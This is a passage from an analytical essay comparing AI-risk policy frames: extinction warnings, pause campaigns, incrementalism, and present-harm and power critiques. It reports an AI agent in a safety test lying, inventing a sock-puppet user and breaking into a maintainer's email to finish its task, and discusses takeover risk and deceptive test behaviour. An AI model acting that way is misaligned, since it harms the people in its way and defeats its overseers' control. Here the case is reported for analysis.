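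The third step is the most disputed. Developers can look inside their systems and correct them partway through, neither of which happened in evolution. MIRI replies that corrections to weak systems show little about strong ones, and that the first attempt at a real superintelligence has to work. How much practice developers get therefore matters a great deal. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *The problem*, estimated that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would cut the chance of a takeover by about a factor of three. MIRI doesn't allow for such a period, though its argument is compatible with one.

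### From a six-month pause to a prohibition

The public campaign began more modestly. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a six-month pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the companies refused to pause, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm. According to The Decoder, the signers included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models.

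The letter attempts to bridge competing frames. It lists propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control over civilization, and its footnotes cite both a paper by Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, leading critics of AI's present harms, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It calls for a verifiable pause but, as Fortune (2023) noted, does not explain how anyone would verify it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for governments to shut down all large computing clusters and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, with no exception for militaries. He and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, expanded the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally for any superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". They suggest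 that international monitoring might apply to any group of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. An online supplement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposes treaty language but acknowledges that its drafters are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch. The total later passed 134,000, about four times as many as signed the institute's earlier pause letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*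 (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, lists Bengio and Hinton beside Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this one proposes a specific remedy, and it still attracted a very broad group of signers. But none of the chief executives of the American frontier companies signed it, although Max Tegmark, the institute's president, invited them all and several had signed the 2023 statement. The breadth of a coalition may depend less on how vague its statement is than on who would have to give something up to meet its demands.

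The signers don't all read the sentence the same way. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark deliberately left the definitions loose and expects lawmakers to work them out once they have the will to act. The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 5% support the unregulated status quo. Tegmark loosely summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent of racing, including people with no opinion.

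### How one forum's talk became more concrete

Members of the camp address outsiders through open letters and argue among themselves on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. Researchers have measured how discussion there changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They collected posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after, and classified 884 of them.

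Close reading of a small sample of posts suggested two ways of discussing risk. Posts about abstract risk concern a future AI that acts on its own, such as one that turns the planet into paperclips because somebody gave it that goal. Posts about tangible risk concern people misusing existing systems, for instance by stripping the safety training from an open model for less than $200. The researchers wrote 32 typical sentences of each kind. Software converted the sentences and posts into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then assigned each post to the kind it resembled more. On 40 posts that the researchers had coded by hand, the software matched their agreed verdict 85% of the time, while pairs of human coders agreed about 80% of the time. With so few test posts, the software's true accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 71% to 93%.

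After ChatGPT's release, the tangible-risk share rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. In a stricter analysis that excluded posts the software classified with low confidence, the shift toward tangible risk was 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate effect. GPT-4's release in March 2023 had a smaller apparent effect of 0.29, which was not statistically significant under the strictest filters. This effect is also hard to separate from the shift after ChatGPT, because the period before GPT-4 includes more than three months when ChatGPT was already available.

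The researchers conclude that the community changed its emphasis without splitting into factions. The change of emphasis is fairly well supported, though most posts stayed abstract and there was no second forum for comparison. The evidence against factions is weaker, because it relies on a finding that, at low confidence thresholds, 94% of authors had written both abstract and tangible posts. Even at the higher rate of 39.5%, there would be only about 350 tangible posts for 454 authors, so at most 77% of authors could have written one, unless a single post can count as both kinds.

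The forum also did not move toward the present-harm frame. The "tangible" risks in this study are mostly malware and weapons, with little about biased software. That focus is useful to campaigners, since a legislator can picture a terrorist using a chatbot more easily than an AI pursuing its own goals.

### The warnings of November 2026

By late 2026, people who feared AI acting on its own had concrete examples too. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one that Christiano described at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that November. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project to complete its task. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, invented a second user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. "It ran into humans as an obstacle," Christiano said, which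 is almost word for word MIRI's second step. The incident weakens the older objection that AI systems run into humans as obstacles only in thought experiments, though one incident can't show that a more capable system would seize power.

Hinton told the same audience that he had spent his career assuming smarter machines would be a good thing. He compared humans supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult.

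Christiano opened with the point he considered most important, a "high risk" that AI would take over within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the decisions and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. If development continues at full speed, he thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip". He thinks many people would probably die, but he would consider it a disaster even if nobody did, because humans would no longer govern themselves. His claim about control differs from MIRI's, which is about extinction.

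A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current trajectory. If a takeover needs a superintelligence, these figures imply that one built without such precautions would have a more than 30% chance of taking over within the year. That is alarming, but MIRI considers success far less likely than he does.

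Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but stressed that he spoke as a private citizen. His position gives him access to the company and an interest in it, though predicting that its industry may bring down governments does not obviously serve that interest.

### A ban, binding rules or a slower pace

People who accept the same warnings disagree about what to do. Some want nobody to build superintelligence. Others would let development continue under binding rules for frontier companies, and others would slow it so that safety work can catch up.

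In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark divides the community into two camps, people who would race to superintelligence "safely" and people who wouldn't race at all. He expects the first group to favor voluntary commitments and the second to favor legal standards like those for medicines. That pairing no longer holds. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argued for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), now supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause as soon as possible, backs his proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

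Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether to pause AI development. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks that learning to align superintelligence will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause and then try hard for an international deal. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Much of the dispute depends on how long alignment will take. One country could slow down enough by itself if it takes a year or two, but only a worldwide halt could last long enough if it takes several generations, as MIRI estimates.

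Modest delays may also achieve less than they seem to. Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help build its successors. Lifland's group calculates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with wide uncertainty. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first call for a slowdown to easing off from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wrote, "You need to stop the car!" After Amodei gave figures, including a 14-day wait that Anthropic will try out itself, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 50 km/h had been too generous and that he should have said 85.

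Supporters of a pause also disagree about who should stop first. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who favors a global pause, criticized activists who concentrate on getting individual companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional version, in which a company halts training, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no one else follows. This version addresses the worry that a pause would hand the lead to a less careful rival, provided the company resumes before it loses its lead.

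The choice of remedy also determines who will support it. A ban attracts people who dislike the idea of superintelligence without needing a technical opinion, which is how Bannon and a papal adviser came to sign the same statement, but it repels AI companies. Because a ban has to cover every country, it also requires cooperation with Beijing, and it is hard to persuade anyone who sees AI as a race with China to accept that. Some advocates leave little room for compromise. According to The Decoder, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that anything short of a treaty shutting AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

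Binding rules can win over people who care about fraud, child safety or honest auditing and have no view on extinction. To gain that support, advocates often leave out their main fear. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the think tank CeSIA describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten groups, most of which had publicly called for limits on AI. The groups named no specific risk because they didn't want to put officials off, and CeSIA declined to sign. CeSIA also found the word "takeover" in only one of 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI. A law won this way may cover the wrong danger, because its sponsors were never told which danger worried the advocates.

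Pacing is directed at the companies, which have the chips and engineers to begin immediately, but it depends on them keeping their word. Supporters of a ban also suspect that the moderates have been bought. The activist who reposted Tegmark's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that most of the movement's money and influence was on the side of racing. Another user replied with a poll in which 60% of 39 voters wanted AGI (AI with human-level general ability) never built, paused now, or paused at some threshold. The poll is too small to prove much, and the activist objected that it included no large donors.

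Christiano's own proposal might appeal across some of these divisions. He wants laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take months at least, possibly six to twelve. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he defends this on national security grounds, because a rival could steal the methods and race ahead while a careful company slowed down. An official who cares only about beating China could accept that reasoning. Christiano admitted that few people share his view.

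### Is the frame testable, demoralizing or good for business?

Andreessen asked people who fear AI for a testable hypothesis. This is hard for them to provide, because MIRI's third step implies that good behavior in tests is no reassurance. If bad behavior confirms the danger and good behavior doesn't count against it, evidence can only strengthen the belief that AI is dangerous.

The timelines make these predictions only partly testable. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* states that superintelligence in two to five years would not surprise MIRI, while more than twenty years would. Few policymakers can wait twenty years to check that prediction. Christiano's estimates have closer dates but are still hard to test. Suppose someone gives equal credence to his 10% estimate of takeover risk and a skeptic's 1%. If 2027 passes without a takeover, that person's credence in Christiano's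 estimate should fall only from 50% to about 48%.

The earlier steps in the argument provide better tests. MIRI predicted that AI would become more stubborn about its goals as it improved at long tasks, and better at deceiving its evaluators. Either prediction could have failed, and the sock-puppet incident is what one would expect if both are right. If highly capable agents consistently accepted correction over a long period, even when that meant failing the task, this should count against the frame. People who hold the frame would be more persuasive if they agreed to that in advance. Extinction can't be tested directly, but regulators already deal with the risk of reactor meltdowns by studying the smaller failures that would lead to one.

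Demoralization is a more practical worry, as it was for Benford's disarmament activists. MIRI thinks alignment could take generations and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that long. The fifth step is meant to prevent despair, since a ban requires no scientific breakthrough. Others in the camp have estimated how much action could help. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tentatively estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of takeover from about 45% to 7%, although he later lowered his estimate of the effect. These figures are guesses, but telling readers that action could greatly reduce the risk gives them more reason to call a senator than telling them everyone will die.

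The charge that extinction talk is advertising fits the 2023 extinction statement better than the Statement on Superintelligence. Executives could sign the 2023 statement without giving anything up, and it made their products sound powerful. They did not sign the Statement on Superintelligence, which would outlaw what they say they are building. Tegmark reports that an employee of one leading company wanted to sign but feared for their career, which would be unusual if the statement served the company's marketing. Critics can reply that warnings may excite investors whatever the speaker intends. That may well be true, and it gives sincere campaigners a reason to accompany every warning with a demand that would hurt AI companies' business.

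## The incrementalist frame

Incrementalists expect AI to take decades to transform the world, because people, firms and laws have to adapt before a new technology can have much effect. They think governments can regulate AI step by step, as they did cars and electricity, so long as they use that time to prepare for shocks. Many accelerationists, and most people who fear extinction from AI, expect the transformation within years.

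*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, states the frame most fully. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they call electricity and the internet normal too.

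### Why better models change the economy slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: AI methods, such as large language models; the applications developers build with them; adoption, the decision to use an application; and diffusion, the spread of adoption through society. Diffusion may require new workplaces, habits and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't cause an equally sudden change in the economy.

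AI applications take a long time to build when mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes. Organizations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so AI may have to learn it separately in each one.

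AI adoption is slowest where safety matters. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

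Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity, which barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first generating station. The gains came when factory owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is at a similar stage. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

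### How people stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they think the danger comes from power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans became powerful through tools, with little change in their biology, and that AI is another tool. They therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and doubt that AI will far outperform those people at many tasks. For example, they predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

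If the incrementalist view is right, ordinary engineering can provide most of the control AI needs. Companies can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, and install circuit breakers that stop it at a preset limit. They can also follow the security rule of "least privilege", which gives a program only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it.

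Incrementalists expect market forces to make AI safer, since badly controlled AI makes costly errors. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while Cruise lost its license and shut down. The market didn't reward caution in social media, because harms were hard to trace to a particular company's product. Incrementalists want regulators to step in where customers can't judge safety.

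Incrementalists place the main defenses against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a criminal, but a spam filter can look for suspicious patterns. Incrementalists also want defenses against bioweapons at the point where someone orders the materials.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They also doubt that organizations would give power to a system that hadn't earned it. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips robbed the store, its owner would shut it down long before it controlled anything important. MIRI responds that a capable system would behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that inspectors can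 examine a model's internals and that AI will also help people detect deception.

### Resilience as the remedy

Experts will probably keep disagreeing about which future is coming, so Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that do no harm if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They reject calculations based on the probability of catastrophe because there are no comparable past cases or precise models to base them on. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself by funding research on how criminals actually use AI, monitoring failures, and telling researchers what evidence would be useful.

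Their larger aim is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Some of the measures should help in any future:

- protecting the free press and fair labor markets
- hiring technical experts into government
- requiring transparency from developers and reports of incidents
- protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems.

Other policies, such as releasing open models, promoting competition and having several regulators, make sense only if AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend them "cautiously", with readiness to change course. They oppose nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI through licenses, export controls or bans on open models. They expect enforcement to become more draconian as training gets cheaper, and they warn that a flaw in one of the few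 permitted models would affect everyone who relied on it.

In frame analysis terms, the incrementalist diagnosis is that people and companies will use AI carelessly or selfishly within institutions that are already weak. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power than about rogue machines, which puts them close to the present-harm and power frames. The prognosis is resilience and rules for each sector. The motive is mostly efficacy, the belief that society has many chances to prevent harm because harm comes from deployment. The frame's weakness is that it conveys little urgency, so few people will protest for measures such as better hospital software. Benford's disarmament activists had the opposite problem, because they frightened themselves into feeling powerless.

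### Believers and tacticians

Tactical incrementalists, who back modest bills while fearing catastrophe, look the same as sincere ones in a list of endorsements. The AI Futures Project, for example, wants a pause, but its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) supports transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". The two sides have since worked on a joint statement.

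People mix belief and policy in other ways too. The critical essay *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but allows that their policy conclusions may be correct, because slowing down defenses while adversaries speed up is especially dangerous with an abnormal technology. The journalist Derek Thompson does nearly the reverse in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, he agrees that AI's effects on jobs have been slow but thinks its dangers justify "extraordinary" limits on what companies may sell.

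Support for a transparency law such as California's SB 53 therefore reveals little about what its supporters expect from AI. Once the law passes, the tacticians will return the next year to ask for licensing requirements, and sincere incrementalists may then join the opposition. Anyone who assumes that all the supporters are incrementalists will instead expect the coalition to be satisfied. The opposite mistake is to treat every modest bill as the first step toward a ban, which insults the supporters who want nothing more. It would help to ask supporters whether they would back a much stronger law if one could pass, since a tactician would.

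### The AI Futures Project's six objections

The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would make today's limits irrelevant. Its reply disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, most of which they discussed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

**Slow diffusion.** The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool, or trying it, isn't diffusion. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two surveys evidently measured different things. A more serious objection to the slow-diffusion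 argument is that the project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few of the usual barriers, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

The project sees no reason why AI must need decades of practice, since teenagers learn to drive in months. AI may just need to learn more from less data. This argument is stronger for driving than for drug trials, where even a brilliant researcher has to wait to see how patients fare. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that self-improvement won't produce superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI. In a footnote, though, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives.

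**Superintelligence.** Narayanan and Kapoor consider intelligence too ill-defined to place on a single scale. The project answers that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. It also doubts that forecasting has reached its limit, given how much forecasters have improved since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that this improvement supports their view, because human ability includes human tools. But they also let the human side benefit from advances in AI, which makes their prediction harder to test, since a team of forecasters could match the AI by copying its answer.

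The project agrees that monitoring and restrictions are valuable while AI is near the human level, but it compares relying on them against something much smarter to using a good password against the Mossad. Spy agencies have excellent security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide restates their view that control without alignment doesn't seem "particularly hard", which doesn't answer the objection. The dispute depends on how capable AI will become.

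Narayanan and Kapoor treat misalignment as a speculative risk, different in kind from nuclear war. The project points out that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of one before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also argues that the erosion of social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor do want to prevent, is just as speculative, and recalls that in early 2020 some people dismissed a COVID pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The guide doesn't answer this objection, which is probably the project's best. Uncertainty about whether a risk is real justifies more research, but not acting as if the risk were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's own support for measures that help in any future suggests that they partly agree.

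According to the project, people should prepare for superintelligence now even if it is 50 years away, as they wish earlier generations had done for climate change and antibiotic resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is futile to write detailed scenarios of that period, much as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for computers.

### Capability and productivity in late 2026

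AI has become much more capable since this exchange. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

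The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable.

The index weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. In 2025 they warned that benchmarks reward what is easy to grade, citing GPT-4's high score on the bar exam, and that unreliable agents struggled with real work. The index measures performance on real work, in the form of paid projects. Reliability is still a problem, since the AI's work fell short on nearly six projects in ten, and METR's headline figure is based on a 50% success rate. But the gap is closing quickly.

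Neither measure tests Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim, that effects will be slow even if capabilities rise fast. They wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view. Productivity is a better test, and so far the data support them. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, an increase at the low end of the range for the past two years. The 2024 adoption study implied that an hour of work with AI yields about a quarter more output. At that rate, moving another 20% of all work hours to AI in one year would add five percentage points to productivity growth, more than twice the total increase reported. Unless something else was lowering productivity, no shift close to that size has happened.

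The job figures are more mixed. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited Thompson's observation that employment was growing even in occupations that looked vulnerable. Six months later, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted, with AI as a possible cause.

Low national productivity doesn't refute the AI Futures Project, however, because the project expects the explosion to begin inside AI companies. Software is better evidence because AI advanced furthest there first. In September 2026, Narayanan noted that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship products only moderately faster, still need human engineers, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with people doing the work that nobody can specify as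 a task. But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That doubling is consistent with both the gradual increase that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted and an early stage of the explosion that the AI Futures Project predicts.

None of these figures shows whether people can control a much more capable system. The sock-puppet agent Christiano described is more relevant. An incrementalist could say that a test exposed the behavior before anyone trusted the agent with something important, as the theory predicts. Yet the agent broke into a real person's email during the test. It had more access than "least privilege" would allow, which shows that the people running AI don't always take the precautions incrementalists assume.

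### Why officials like the frame, and whether it leaves them enough time

Officials who accept the frame can start with existing laws and agencies. In a course on AI governance, Aalborg University concludes that Denmark can mostly adapt its current rules if AI is normal, but might need new institutions if AI is exceptional. Officials who accept the frame also don't have to decide which experts are right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

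The frame's name also helps it spread. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, predicts that "AI as Normal Technology" could become a catchphrase for policy experts, and that people will misread it. The reviewer stresses that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. An official who takes "normal" to mean "leave it alone" accepts the paper's reassurance but ignores the remedy it proposes.

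Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which are hard for the US government to secure. Restrictions on AI companies look easier, because a president can impose them alone and the companies bear the burden. By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had still seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both sides of the debate support.

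The AI Futures Project's charge that the frame prepares too late is strongest here. If METR's trend continued, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in the two years a law might take to pass and take effect. Slow diffusion may not give defenders much extra time either. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Hospitals, schools and power grids do, so the delays that protect workers from sudden change leave these institutions exposed to criminals with new tools. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions wouldn't give defenders much more time, because openly available models are only months behind the best ones. That is a good reason to build defenses quickly, as incrementalists have always recommended, but "gradual" describes that schedule poorly.

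Their position has shifted a little. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote, Narayanan defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research lab that will study the prospects of self-improvement, among other things, and wrote that resilience "must become central". Narayanan now considers fully autonomous self-improvement a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence, because it could remove the human bottleneck that keeps people in control. A rule against it would have to take effect before any harm occurred and would restrict how companies develop AI, which incrementalists have usually preferred not to regulate.

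## Frames built on present harm and on who holds power

Many people who are less calm about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor share their worries about inequality, surveillance and concentrated power. Some focus on the harm AI has already done, and others on the few companies that control it. Neither group needs to forecast how capable AI will become, so their case is easier to defend than a prediction about superintelligence. It is also easier to explain to people who already feel AI's effects, such as higher electricity bills.

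### The people AI has already harmed

The present-harm frame grew out of research on systems already in use. Researchers found face-analysis software that made far more errors on some groups than others, a hospital algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and language models biased against speakers of African American English. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, cites all three as harms that can be identified without speculation.

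In this view, companies build AI from the data and labor of people who have no say in it, then use it on people who can't easily refuse. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after losing her job at Google over a paper on the dangers of large language models. According to TIME, DAIR studies the industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South. TIME also reports that Gebru regards talk of sentient machines as part of an effort to hide these workers.

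DAIR's *Research philosophy* proposes to "refuse, interrogate, and reshape" AI systems together with the communities they affect. DAIR pays community members for their part in the research, as it does researchers, and puts their needs ahead of deadlines and publications. It helped launch an association of data workers in Kenya that campaigns for better conditions and mental health support. It also builds its own AI tools, and has used satellite images and computer vision to study how apartheid still shapes South African neighborhoods. DAIR is motivated both by a sense of duty and by a belief that its work can make a difference. The MacArthur Foundation's page on an $800,000 grant, *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, gives DAIR's founding belief as "AI is not inevitable, its harms are preventable".

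Years of work with one community produce good evidence about that community, but legislators have to write rules for everybody. Others in this tradition have done more work on such general rules, and Oldenburg and Papyshev credit critical scholars with influencing the European Union's AI Act.

The frame is strongest when its holders point to gaps in how companies define safety. Frontier developers publish frameworks that list the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards, mainly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and escape from human control. As Silva and Oduro point out, most of these frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. A model could disadvantage Black applicants for jobs and housing nationwide without requiring added safeguards under those frameworks. NVIDIA and Cohere do cover discriminatory outcomes, so the omission isn't technically necessary.

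Silva and Oduro also used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because the study normally counts work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and add a check that doesn't depend on the labels. Among 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The others included studies of toxicity filters and alignment training that harmed speakers of African American English. These filters and training methods are safety measures, so it is hard to see why the harm they cause shouldn't count as a safety problem.

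### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru's other line of research concerns the beliefs of people who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). With the philosopher Émile P. Torres, she coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four look forward to technology that transforms or surpasses human beings. Rationalism here means the community around forums such as LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement to do good as efficiently as possible, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

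Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarizes a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres, which argues that the TESCREAL ideologies share members, funding and historical roots. Eugenicists developed transhumanism in the twentieth century, and Gebru and Torres find the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ in the ideologies that grew out of it. They also find a shared story in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. They think this story benefits AI companies, which can call themselves guardians of humanity while they release unsafe products and gather power.

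The history may explain why some people find superintelligence so important, but it can't show whether they are wrong. Researchers now measure algorithmic bias using the statistics of correlation and regression, which were pioneered by Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics. The bundle also puts Andreessen together with Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety work, although the two want nearly opposite laws. Torres's answer, quoted in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that effective accelerationists and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Even if that is true of the distant future, the two movements disagree sharply about what companies should be allowed to do next year, which is what legislators have to decide.

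Gebru and Torres have a better argument about engineering. Engineers test a product against its intended use. Nobody can write such a test for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems."

MIRI also distrusts safety tests because it worries about deception. Both arguments lead to the conclusion that nobody should be building AGI. Strictly following the present-harm frame's advice would mean giving up general-purpose chatbots, which goes much further than requiring companies to check for bias, even though people often see this frame as the moderate alternative to fear of extinction.

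### Who controls AI, and who pays for it

In the power frame, the danger is that a handful of companies will own a technology everyone depends on, while the public supplies the land, water and electricity. Gage writes that the AI Populists, who hold the left-wing version, think most people are open to AI itself but object to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with it. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also blames governments, arguing that talk of AGI makes AI look inevitable, which gives officials an excuse to ignore what current systems are doing to their constituents. The institute says the US government acted as the industry's "chief enabler" under both Biden and Trump.

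The MAGA Populists on the right also blame many of these companies. Gage describes them as in "open war" with the Tech Right over preemption and surveillance, and says the Tech Right's own voters are turning against data centers and higher electricity rates. The populists want to protect children and keep their states free to pass laws. The left's remedies are more economic: antitrust cases, subpoenas, public ownership, and a "token tax" (presumably a levy on the units of text that models process), which would get the companies to negotiate.

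Data centers have been the most effective issue for both versions. In an Annenberg survey of 1,320 people in the summer of 2026, which Gage cites, 61% of voters opposed a data center near their home and 14% supported one. Opponents are motivated by anger at somebody in particular and by good evidence that action works. They can go to a zoning meeting and win, which is a more direct way to act than signing a statement about extinction. Opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That November, by Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

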